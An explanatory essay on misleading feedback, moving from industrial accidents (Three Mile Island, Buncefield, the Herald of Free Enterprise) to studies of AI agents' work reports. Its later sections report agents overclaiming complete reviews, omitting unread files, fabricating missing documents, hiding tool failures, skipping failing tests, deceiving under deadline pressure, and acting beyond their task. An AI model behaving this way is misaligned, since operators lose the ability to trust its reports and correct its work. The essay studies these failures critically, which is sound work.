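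The current edition is Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard* (2016), which the FAA still listed on its website in August 2026. It repeats the four feedback guidelines almost word for word. The FAA explains in the foreword that a primary reason for the revision was to comply with its rules for preparing standards. The 2003 edition suggested giving users access to the raw data that the automation processes, as one way to monitor it. The 2016 edition still requires that users be able to monitor the automation but omits this helpful suggestion. In the tank example, the raw data would include the level readings that expose the loss.

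Cardosi, Zuschlag and Lennertz (2021), in *Updating the 2016 FAA Human Factors Design Standard (HF-STD-001B)*, drafted a replacement for the automation chapter. They ask for immediate feedback on commands, and accept a sign that the action is in progress when the result will take time. They distinguish observability, which lets users see what the system is doing, from transparency, which lets them understand why it is doing it and what it will do next. They also call for an indication when data are incomplete, missing, unreliable or invalid, or when the system is relying on backup data. Without this indication, an operator may take an old reading from tank B as proof that the transfer worked.

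### How much research supports the guidance

When O'Hara and colleagues prepared their guidance in 2010, they found much less research on interfaces to automation than on subjects such as trust and levels of automation. The existing work covered very general features of interfaces rather than specific designs. Many of the studies they reviewed had also used students doing fairly simple tasks on desktop computers, and they were unsure how far the findings would apply to professional operators in a nuclear plant.

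That weakness probably extends to the NRC's current guidelines. O'Hara and Fleger, who wrote the *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020), had both worked on the 2010 paper, and most of the guidelines on automation cite a 2015 report by O'Hara. The advice is sensible, and the tank example shows why several items matter, but it is better read as expert judgement than as a set of separately tested rules.

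Research on interfaces, especially on transparency, has grown since 2010, and the field as a whole is no longer sparse. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a systematic review of how transparency relates to operators' awareness, workload and performance, as well as Skraaning and Jamieson's study of its benefits. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) is a systematic review of work on autonomous shipping that covers interface design, human factors and regulation.

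Much of this work, however, is about helping people understand automation while it runs, and less of it is about showing that a finished task has reached its goal. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described research on checking agents' work afterwards as sparse. Their own evidence comes from 14 people verifying web tasks, a very different group from the trained control-room crews that O'Hara and colleagues had in mind.

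## How feedback misleads

Feedback misleads when an operator would receive the same signal whether or not the task had reached its goal. The "sequence complete" message in the tank transfer had this defect, and investigators have found that it contributed to serious accidents. At a nuclear plant, a light showed that a command had been sent, not whether it had been carried out. At an oil depot, a gauge froze while a tank kept filling. On a ferry, the captain heard nothing and assumed that all was well. A nuclear design guideline describes another case, in which an automatic controller hides a fault by continuing to meet its target. An AI agent can also mislead by writing something untrue in a work report, which none of these cases requires.

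### A command shown as its effect

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The steam generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water, so the cooling water grew hotter and expanded, and its pressure rose. A relief valve then opened, as designed, to let some of it out. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The reactor shut itself down eight seconds after the first pump stopped, but the radioactive material in its core kept producing heat and still needed cooling water.

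The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, when the pressure had dropped far enough, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), led by John Kemeny, calculated that about 32,000 gallons (120 cubic metres) of cooling water escaped in the first 100 minutes, through the valve and a drain line that the operators were using. That was over a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system.

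A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had shut. Electric power opened the valve, and cutting the power was the command to close it. The light showed only that the power was off. This is accurate enough when the valve works, because the valve closes whenever the power goes off. Operators most need the light when the valve sticks open, and that is the only time it is wrong.

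Designers have a reason to build lights this way, because the command already exists as an electrical signal in the control circuit, whereas showing the valve's position requires a sensor on the valve. But a light connected to the command can't show faults further along. A position sensor partly shares this limitation, since it shows where a part of the valve is, not whether water is flowing through it. A flow or temperature reading from the pipe beyond the valve is closer to outcome evidence.

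The Commission found that the same valve had stuck open about a year before the accident, and that the light was installed in the control room afterwards. The light was a response to that failure, but it could not show that the valve was stuck open. The fault was not isolated, since relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with reactors from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox.

### Would a better indicator have prevented the accident?

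A light connected to the valve itself would have prevented the accident only if the operators had noticed it, believed it, known how to respond, and acted before the core lost too much water.

The evidence on timing favours the claim. A second valve, the block valve, could close off the same pipe. The Commission concluded that if the operators had realised the relief valve was open and closed the block valve, the accident would have been little more than a minor inconvenience for the company. In September 1977, a relief valve had also stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same supplier. The operators there closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, and there were no serious consequences. They had more time to spare than the operators at Three Mile Island, because Davis-Besse was running at 9% of its power and Three Mile Island at 97%. But the first signs of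 ruptured fuel rods at Three Mile Island date from about 6 a.m., two hours into the accident, so the operators probably had well over 20 minutes to close the block valve.

The operators might not have noticed the light at once. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away, because "It wasn't giving us any useful information." Some important indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind.

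Operators can miss an accurate light in a crowded control room. That morning, emergency pumps had started up to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve on each of the two lines stopped any water from getting through. Two lights on the same panel correctly showed that these valves were closed, but the operators missed both for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one light, and the Commission could not explain why they missed the other. If the operators had taken as long to notice an accurate light for the relief valve, they would still have had plenty of time to close the block valve.

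Whether they would have believed it is harder to judge, because they already had a good deal of evidence that water was escaping.

| Time | Indication | What it meant | How the operators responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two hours | Temperatures of up to 285°F (141°C) in the pipe below the relief valve | The valve was open | Put it down to leftover heat |
| From about 4:02 | Pressure falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose | Water was escaping, and some was soon boiling | Concluded that the system had too much water |
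| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump of the reactor building | A leak | Later stopped the sump pumps, not knowing where the water came from |
| 4:20 | Neutron count above normal | Steam in the core | Did not recognise its meaning |
| Soon after 5:00 | Violent shaking of the main cooling pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water | Switched the pumps off to protect them |

The pipe temperature was the closest thing to a direct reading of the valve. Under one emergency procedure, 200°F (93°C) in the pipe meant an open valve, and under another, operators were to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, and the pipe had been hotter than 130°F for weeks. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered earlier readings of around 200°F. He also knew the relief valve had opened briefly, and he expected the pipe to take a while to cool.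 Both explanations were reasonable, and together they made a reading far above the 130°F limit look normal.

The false light was probably part of the reason the other readings seemed harmless. The Commission found that the operators failed to heed those readings while relying on the light and believing the valve closed. A correct light would probably have removed that reason, since "relief valve open" leaves much less to interpret than a hot pipe does. Still, operators who explained away so many readings might have explained away a correct light too, perhaps by deciding it was faulty.

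The operators' training is a more serious problem for the claim. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began pumping about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the cooling system. The operators soon cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. They saw the water level in the pressurizer rising, and they had been trained never to let the system fill completely with water, because its pressure would then be hard to control. The Commission found that the full flow would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open.

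The pressurizer level was a proxy for the amount of water in the whole system. The gauge was working, and the water in the pressurizer was rising. But between five and six minutes into the accident, steam bubbles began forming in the reactor and pushing water from it into the pressurizer, so the level kept rising as the core came closer to being uncovered. A more accurate gauge would have misled the operators in the same way.

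Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 incident, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also cut back the emergency water, and that none of the five licensed operators involved objected. They were reluctant to restart it even after working out why the level reading had gone off the scale. According to Derivan, Babcock & Wilcox would fail a trainee who broke its rule about controlling the emergency water. The company had not understood that a leak from the top of the pressurizer could make the level rise while the system was losing water.

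Derivan has a personal interest in clearing the operators, but the official findings support much of this account. The Commission also wrote that the operators were "conditioned" to maintain a certain level, and it described an internal warning at Babcock & Wilcox after Davis-Besse that never reached other plants. Derivan complains that the official inquiries avoided blaming the supplier's ignorance. This is a little unfair to the Commission, which reported that the regulator, the utility and its suppliers also lacked understanding, though it still called the operators' actions the major factor.

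A light that showed the valve's real position would probably have prevented the accident of 28 March, because the operators had a long time to see it and the response was simple. But the light wouldn't have corrected their belief about the pressurizer level. If a pipe had broken at the top of the pressurizer instead, there would have been no valve light to check, and their training would still have led them to cut back the water. The Commission concluded that, with so many deficiencies in training, procedures and control-room design, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable".

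A better candidate for the missing indicator is a display that compares the temperature of the cooling water with its boiling point at the current pressure. The operators could see the temperature and the pressure, but nothing on the panel showed them directly that this combination meant the water was turning to steam. The display would have warned of a leak from any source, because it tracks the water that cools the core rather than the state of one valve. Members of the Commission disagreed about whether control rooms needed complete modernisation, but all agreed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident significantly easier to manage.

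### A reading that freezes

Operators usually notice when an instrument goes blank or shows an impossible number. A frozen instrument is harder to detect because it keeps showing a believable value that was correct until recently.

In December 2005, operators at Buncefield, an oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, received misleading feedback. The official account is *Buncefield* (2011), by the Competent Authority, made up of the British safety and environmental regulators acting together. At 18:50 on Saturday 10 December, petrol from a pipeline began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6,000 cubic metres. An automatic gauge measured the level and displayed it in the control room. At 03:05 the next morning, the displayed level stopped rising although the tank was still filling. At 05:37, petrol began to spill out of vents in the roof.

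By then the reading had not changed for 2 hours and 32 minutes. The pipeline had been delivering 550 cubic metres an hour before a late increase. At that rate, about 1,400 cubic metres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, would have entered during those hours without appearing on the display.

The gauging system also had three alarms, set at successively higher levels. All three used the same gauge, though a supervisor who relied on them might have thought of them as three layers of protection. Once the reading froze below the lowest alarm level, none of them could sound. Supervisors at the depot usually waited for an alarm instead of following the level themselves, so the same fault that froze the display also removed their prompt to look at it.

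The tank also had an independent switch near the top, which was supposed to sound an alarm and shut off the incoming pipelines if the petrol got that high. Engineers could test the switch with a lever, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The contractor that installed the switch seems to have thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. The lever was then either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. A disabled switch of this kind gives no sign of trouble, because a working one is also silent until the tank is too full.

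Members of the public and waiting tanker drivers, all outside the control room, saw a white cloud of vapour from the overflow and alerted staff. The cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, which started a pump for firefighting water, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. By then more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. Nobody died, but the explosion injured over 40 people and the fire burned for five days.

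A flat reading is suspicious only if the level should be changing, so to spot a frozen gauge the supervisors needed to know that petrol was entering Tank 912 and roughly how fast. They couldn't see the flow rate in that pipeline, or even whether it was running, because people elsewhere controlled it. In principle they could work out the flow from how fast a tank filled, but that calculation depends on the gauge that had frozen. The task was harder still when a tank was also supplying road tankers.

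The layout of the control room added to the problem, because one screen served all the tanks and could fully show only one at a time, with the others stacked behind it. On the night of the accident, the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack. The Competent Authority also found evidence that the supervisors were confused about which pipeline was filling which tank, so anyone who did look at the tank's level might not have thought it odd that it wasn't moving.

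Some supervisors had lost confidence in the system and brought in a small alarm clock, which they sometimes used as an additional reminder that a tank was nearly full. A clock is an independent check because it doesn't share the gauge's faults, but its accuracy depends on the assumed flow rate. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. A tank with 2,000 cubic metres of space left takes 3 hours and 38 minutes to fill at the lower rate, and 2 hours and 13 minutes at the higher rate. If a supervisor set the clock by the lower rate, the alarm would sound about 85 minutes late.

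The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August, which was plenty of warning that it was unreliable. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and at other times called in the contractor. Each quick repair restored a believable reading and made the fault easier to forget. The depot's electronic defects log had no record of these failures, the operations manager did not know how often they happened, and the contractor never properly identified the cause. The Competent Authority counts the poor logging and maintenance among the most important root causes of the accident, underlying the technical failure of the gauge and the switch.

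The gauging equipment at Buncefield could have helped to detect its own fault. Operators could enter a tank's intended movement and receive an alarm if the level behaved differently, but it seems nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. Later versions could compare a tank's level with data on its filling and raise an alarm if the level stayed still unexpectedly. Both methods check a reading against something that should change with it, as the balance between tanks A and B does.

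Even a supervisor who spotted the problem would have struggled to stop the flow. The screen had a red emergency stop button that was supposed to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the button could lead an operator to believe that a valve had closed when it had not. To stop the pipeline, a supervisor had to telephone another terminal, use a manual call point on the neighbouring site, or rely on the high-level switch.

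### Silence taken for success

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the vehicle deck, and the ship capsized just outside the port. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the number of deaths as 193. Mr Justice Sheen's report of the formal investigation, published in September 1987, listed 188 confirmed deaths.

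The delegate in this case was a person rather than an automated system. The assistant bosun, a member of the deck crew, was supposed to close the doors but was asleep in his cabin when the ship sailed. The case is still relevant because the captain, David Lewry, was in the position of an operator. He had delegated a task, was responsible for the result, and could not see the doors from the bridge, which had no indicator to show whether they were open or shut.

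The ship's standing orders told heads of department to report any deficiency that would leave the ship unready for sea. If the captain had received no report by sailing time, he was to assume the ship was ready in all respects. On the evening of the accident, the chief officer came to the bridge and reported nothing about the doors, and Lewry did not ask. Sheen held that Lewry was entitled to assume his crew were qualified to do their jobs, but should not have assumed that they had done them.

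This arrangement fails because silence has several possible causes. Someone may have checked the doors and found them shut, nobody may have checked them, or the person who would have reported the problem may be asleep, and the captain cannot tell which. A rule of reporting only problems therefore works only while the people or devices that report them are working. When the assistant bosun fails to do his job, he is also least likely to report it. The high-level switch at Buncefield had the same weakness, and so does operation by exception.

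The ferry was supposed to have a second check. A company instruction required the officer in charge of loading the vehicle deck to make sure that the bow doors were secure when leaving port. Sheen found that officers had come to interpret this as a duty to see that somebody was at the controls, ready to close the doors. They had replaced the goal condition, closed doors, with a proxy signal they could observe earlier, before leaving for their next duty. Someone standing at the controls is roughly like an acknowledgement, since it suggests that the instruction has reached a person who can carry it out.

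In 1985 the captain of a sister ship pointed out that the bridge had no way to tell whether the bow and stern doors were closed, and asked the company for an indicator. Managers ashore dismissed the request, and one of them remarked that the company already paid someone to close the doors. That reply confuses assigning a task with knowing that it is complete. The company's ships had already gone to sea with doors open at least five times.

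The case for a better indicator is stronger here than at Three Mile Island. Lewry had no theory that would have led him to misread a light for the doors, and there was no flood of alarms to hide it. He also only had to wait if the light showed the doors were open. The company fitted indicator lights to its other ships within days of the disaster. Such a light needs a sensor on the doors, because a light connected to the closing control would repeat the error at Three Mile Island. A required report of "doors closed" would also have helped, if the person making it had looked at the doors. Under that rule, Lewry would have known to stay in port if he heard no report.

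### A target met while a fault grows

In the fourth mechanism, every signal is accurate and the automation does what the operator asked. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate it with the leaking tank whose level an automatic controller keeps constant. They use the example to explain a design guideline, not to report an accident, but the arithmetic shows why the problem would arise in any system of this kind.

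Suppose a tank supplies a factory with 8 cubic metres of water an hour, and a controller adjusts a pump to keep the tank at its target level. The pump can deliver up to 20 cubic metres an hour. The volume in the tank changes according to a simple sum:

change per hour = pump flow − factory use − leak

The controller keeps the change at zero, so the pump flow must equal the factory's use plus the leak.

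| Leak (m³ per hour) | Pump flow (m³ per hour) | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | On target |
| 5 | 13 | On target |
| 12 | 20, its maximum | On target |
| 14 | 20, its maximum | Falling by 2 m³ per hour |

An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the leak exceeds 12 cubic metres an hour. By then the leak is taking more water than the factory uses, and the pump has no capacity left to compensate. The level then starts to fall, which looks like a sudden failure even though the leak may have been growing for days. The pump flow would have shown the leak from the beginning, because it would have been above the expected 8 cubic metres an hour.

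The better a controller holds a tank at its target level, the less an operator can learn from that level. A simple controller sets the pump speed in proportion to the shortfall, so it needs some shortfall to keep the pump running. If the tank leaks, the level settles slightly below the target, which an attentive operator might notice. A more sophisticated controller keeps adjusting the pump until the shortfall is gone, so the operator no longer has this sign of the leak.

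When the level finally starts to drop, the operator has to find out quickly whether the fault is in the automation or in the equipment it controls. The level falls in the same way whether the tank is leaking or the pump has broken down, so the operator also needs to see the pump flow to tell the two apart. A falling level with the pump at its maximum of 20 suggests that water is escaping or that the factory is using far more than usual. If the pump is at 3, the fault is more likely to be in the pump or its controller. An operator who wrongly blames the controller may switch to manual control and go on pumping water into a leaking tank.

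O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend a display that shows the automation together with the parts of the plant it acts on. For the tank, the display would show the level, the pump flow and the factory's use side by side, ideally with the pump flow expected when nothing is leaking. Their guideline mentions the display mainly as a way to diagnose the fault once the controller can no longer hold the level. The table suggests that it would be at least as useful earlier, while the level is still on target and an operator has time to repair the tank. An automatic sequence that waits only for the correct level would go on to its next step despite the leak.

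## When AI agents report on their own work

An engineer decided in advance what would switch the valve light at Three Mile Island on or off, so an operator who learned what that was would know how to read the light from then on. An AI agent ends each task by writing a new report, which may be a sentence or a page long. No designer has fixed what the word "done" depends on, so an operator who works it out for one report may be wrong about the next.

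Suppose an operator asks an agent to check the 20 files of a payment program for security flaws. The agent decides whether its report covers the whole review or only the flaws it found. It also chooses the wording, and "I reviewed the code" could mean that it read all 20 files line by line or ran a single keyword search. If one file would not open, the agent might leave that out. This freedom is useful because an indicator light could not explain that 19 files are sound and the twentieth needs a specialist. But the report is not an independent check, because the agent that did the work also wrote the report.

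Even an accurate report can be hard to use. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI's guide to the model warns that final answers after long tasks may keep abbreviations and jargon from the model's own reasoning or from other agents. The guide suggests telling the model to write for a reader who has not followed the progress updates.

### Overclaiming, omission, admission and error

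Reports on the 20-file review can go wrong in different ways, and one of the four below does not go wrong at all.

| What the agent did | What it reported | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 14 files | It reviewed all 20 files | Overclaiming |
| Opened 14 files | It found two flaws (no mention of the other six files) | Omission |
| Opened 14 files | It reviewed 14 files and did not open the other six | Honest admission |
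| Opened 20 files and misread one | It reviewed all 20 files and found no flaws | Plain error |

The software that runs an agent usually keeps a transcript of every file the agent opened and every command it ran. Anyone can detect overclaiming by comparing the report with the transcript, without knowing whether the agent "meant" to mislead or whether the payment program is safe. This comparison does not reveal the plain error, because the transcript shows that the agent did open all 20 files, so somebody has to find the flaw in the code itself.

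When an agent admits that it failed a task, its report is accurate and the operator learns what remains to be done. An agent can also do the work well but report it falsely, as when it finds every flaw in a program but describes a test that it never ran. The operator therefore has to judge the state of the work and the truth of the report separately.

### A test with files left unread

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents give each kind of report. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five jobs, each requiring an agent to review a set of files: planning a software team's next block of work from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of computer infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release.

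The researchers tested twelve models and ran each job 20 times per model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software jobs, which left 1,140 runs. The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, as they would for a paying customer, and the four open-weight models (which anyone can download) ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each set of files was small enough to fit in every model's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. In the instructions, the researchers put no pressure on the agents and asked each one to explain how it had scoped its review.

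A file counted as "touched" if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file, so an agent that saw one such line of a 500-line file received credit for the whole file. This generous rule allows for agents that sensibly search a file instead of reading it from top to bottom. A separate AI model then compared each report with the list of touched files and sorted the runs into four groups.

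| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs, ended with a misleading report.

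Reports that did not mention the unread files were counted as misleading, along with those that falsely claimed a complete review, because the agents had been instructed to explain what they had reviewed. Counting only false claims would also have distorted the comparison between models. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed completeness in just 10% of its incomplete runs, by far the lowest rate of the twelve models, but did not mention the gap in another 66%. Claude Opus 5 claimed a complete review in 59% of its incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the rest, which gave it the lowest misleading rate overall. The highest was 96%, for GPT-5.6-luna.

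To find out whether the false reports mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, while agents that falsely claimed to have done so missed 58%, about 1.8 times as many. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 77%, but they had warned their operators. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 2% of the time otherwise. This link between reading and detection is strong, but the 1.8 figure is less certain because it pools five jobs that differed in how hard the defects were to spot and how often agents overclaimed.

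Even among the runs that opened every file, 18% read less than half of the lines. An agent can therefore truthfully tell an operator that it opened all the files and still have missed a defect in a payments service.

These rates do not apply to agent work in general. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, with evidence scattered across many files, because simpler sets did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. Still, an operator is least likely to repeat a long and tedious review by hand, and so relies most on the agent's report for that kind of job.

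A natural remedy is to have the agent hand parts of the job to subagents, as many agents can. Each subagent is another agent that works on one part and sends back its findings. Smyth and colleagues tested this with six models in 1,200 more runs, requiring subagents in half of them and prohibiting them in the other half. Requiring subagents raised the share of reviews that touched every file, although the change was not clear for one of the GPT models.

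When subagents were required, between 83% and 100% of the reports on the remaining incomplete reviews were misleading, depending on the model. For the Claude models, the rate was higher than without subagents. For the GPT models, it was at or near 100% either way. The increase does not prove that subagents make an agent less honest, because using them changed which reviews ended up incomplete. The ones still unfinished may have been those whose gaps were harder to notice.

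### Reports from real projects

A benchmark can show that agents overclaim under chosen conditions, but not how often developers encounter false reports in their own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations between developers and coding agents. They randomly sampled sessions, took one report from each, and compared 435 reports with the agents' records up to that point.

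Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish. This definition is broader than overclaiming because it also covers an agent that presents a guess about the cause of a bug as a fact.

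The 37% and the 80% from OverclaimBench therefore measure different things and can't be compared directly. The 80% is a share of incomplete reviews only, and it depends only on whether the agent disclosed the unread files. The 37% covers reports on both finished and unfinished work, and one bad claim is enough for a report to count, even if the others are good. The 37% may be somewhat low for these 435 reports, because the researchers did not count claims for which the evidence was missing. It may also not hold elsewhere, since all the sessions came from public projects whose developers had chosen to publish their logs.

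To find out what the false claims were about, Yang and colleagues used a different set of conversations, in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | After testing a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, the agent assured the user that it would start without hanging. It hung. |
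| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when the folder held ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed silent audio on one component, though no test had singled it out. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent placed a fix in a set of changes that had been final for over an hour before the fix existed. |

The plugin is typical of the largest category, because the agent had run a real test and it had passed. An accurate report would have described the test and added that the agent had not yet checked startup in the real program. The table covers only false claims that users caught and agents conceded, so it may underrepresent kinds that are harder to catch.

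In two of the cases, an agent did real work but did not produce the result the operator wanted. In the first, the agent had to update a pull request (a proposed change waiting to be merged into a project) that came from a contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project). The agent merged the necessary changes, passed 225 tests, pushed (uploaded) the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch of the main repository instead of the branch in the contributor's fork that the pull request followed, so the pull request was not updated.

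The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected, which changed nothing. It then discovered that it had been using the wrong repository, connected to the fork, and pushed the merged version there. A final check confirmed that the pull request now pointed to the right version and could be merged cleanly. The 225 tests had really passed, but they did not check where the agent pushed the code.

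In the second case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had found the service healthy, but its result listed an older version of the code. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not yet started. The health check was accurate about the version it tested, as the gauge at Three Mile Island was accurate about the pressurizer, but the agent wrongly applied the result to a version that nobody had tested.

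False reports take time to correct. Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the first false report to the last activity that dealt with it. On average, users needed 4.3 more conversation turns, and agents spent 12.7 minutes responding and running tools. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. One case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's reading, thinking and typing.

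Some of this effort would have been needed even if the report had been honest. In the pull request case, someone would have had to push the code to the fork anyway, and an honest report would only have started that work sooner. It is also hard to tell how much the false reports affected users' mood. The researchers labelled 40% of the users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, against 18% of messages from other sessions, but a user whose software is still broken has a reason to be annoyed whatever the report said. The figures also cover only the false claims that somebody challenged. A false claim that nobody notices takes no time to correct, but it may cause problems later in other work.

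### What users notice

Unnoticed mistakes are also the main difficulty in learning from users' experiences. *Babysitting AI Agents* draws on 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. With the help of an AI classifier, the researchers identified 6,623 accounts of an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected, and divided them into 23 categories and seven groups.

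| Group | Share of accounts | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress, or stopping too soon |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction or departing from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reporting actions that the agent never took |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Acting outside the task, or without asking |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Flattering the user, or sounding too certain |
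| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing private data |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Marking failing tests to be skipped so that the rest pass |

False accounts of the agent's own actions made up 10.3% of the total, the fourth most common of the 23 categories. One user later discovered that an agent had reported updating 15 files but had missed one. The percentages measure how often people write about each problem, and the researchers do not treat them as failure rates. Users can post about a false report only after discovering that it was false, so this category is probably undercounted more than one like flattery, which is easy to see in the agent's reply.

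The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to read short scenarios, each covering five of the 23 categories, and score how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Failures rated more severe also tended to be rated harder to notice. The correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exact opposites. The failures rated both severe and hard to notice included false accounts of the agent's actions, bypassing security controls, and taking drastic steps without permission.

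These ratings are opinions about scenarios, and nobody measured whether the participants would have caught the failures. In 178 of the 365 ratings, the participant had never knowingly experienced the failure. Those who had experienced it tended to rate it as less serious and easier to notice, perhaps because experience teaches people what to look for. However, the "experienced" group consists only of people who noticed the failure, because anyone who had believed a false report would have sincerely answered that they had never received one.

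People also have trouble recalling these failures without prompting. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure of delegation, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories. After they read the scenarios, each of the 23 was recognised from experience by at least one participant. An organisation that asks its staff whether their agents report accurately will therefore hear about only some of the problems, unless it gives them examples to compare with their own work.

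### When something blocks the task

All the files in OverclaimBench were readable, so an agent could always have made its report true by doing the rest of the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues removed that option in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which gave 11 models 200 tasks that contained an obstacle, such as a broken tool or a file that did not exist. An honest agent would report the obstacle. It could also guess or make up sample data, as long as it disclosed this.

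| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered anyway | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Gave a definite answer | 76.4% |
| The file is unreadable, but one with a similar name is not | Answered from the similar file | 53.6% |
| The agent has no tool for downloading the file | Left out the failed download | 72.0% |
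| The file does not exist | Left out the failed download | 60.7% |

In the last two kinds of task, some agents wrote the missing document themselves and saved it under the requested name. This happened in 22% of the runs without a download tool and 45% of the runs with a nonexistent file. An operator who looked in the folder would find a file with the right name and plausible contents. Inspecting the result is usually better than trusting the report, but here it would mislead the operator unless they compared the document with its supposed source.

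Guo and colleagues also varied the instructions for three of the models. Many of the original tasks required an answer in a fixed form, such as one option from a list. Without that requirement, the share of runs in which DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, and the other two models improved by 22.5 and 35 percentage points. An operator who requires a choice between A, B, C and D leaves the agent no place to answer "I could not open the file". Developers often impose fixed formats so that other software can read the answers, but they could easily add an option for failure.

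Adding an instruction not to guess and to report anything abnormal also helped. The three models' rates of hidden failure fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. This is a large improvement, but at least a quarter of blocked tasks still ended in a hidden failure.

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better in some conditions. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, tools and requirements, but one adds a reason or an opportunity to mislead. For example, an editor might warn that a missed deadline will count as failure, or an automated system might check only whether the attachments are present.

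In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the outcome, the models gave deceptive reports 2% to 24% of the time in the neutral versions and 27% to 81% of the time in the versions with an inducement. The effect was larger in long tasks with several stages, where the average increase was 56 percentage points and Grok 4.5 went from 3% to almost 100%. An AI model judged whether the reports were deceptive, and it agreed with human volunteers on 97 of 100 sampled cases. A low rate of deception under neutral conditions is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will report when a deadline is close, and deadlines are common in delegated work.

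The low neutral rates seem to conflict with OverclaimBench, where agents misled their operators most of the time without any pressure. Part of the difference comes from how the rates are calculated. Xu and colleagues divide by all tasks, while OverclaimBench's 80% is a share of incomplete runs only. The tasks also differ. A broken tool returns an explicit error message that the agent can pass on, but an agent that has left six of 20 files unread gets no such message and has to keep count to report the gap.

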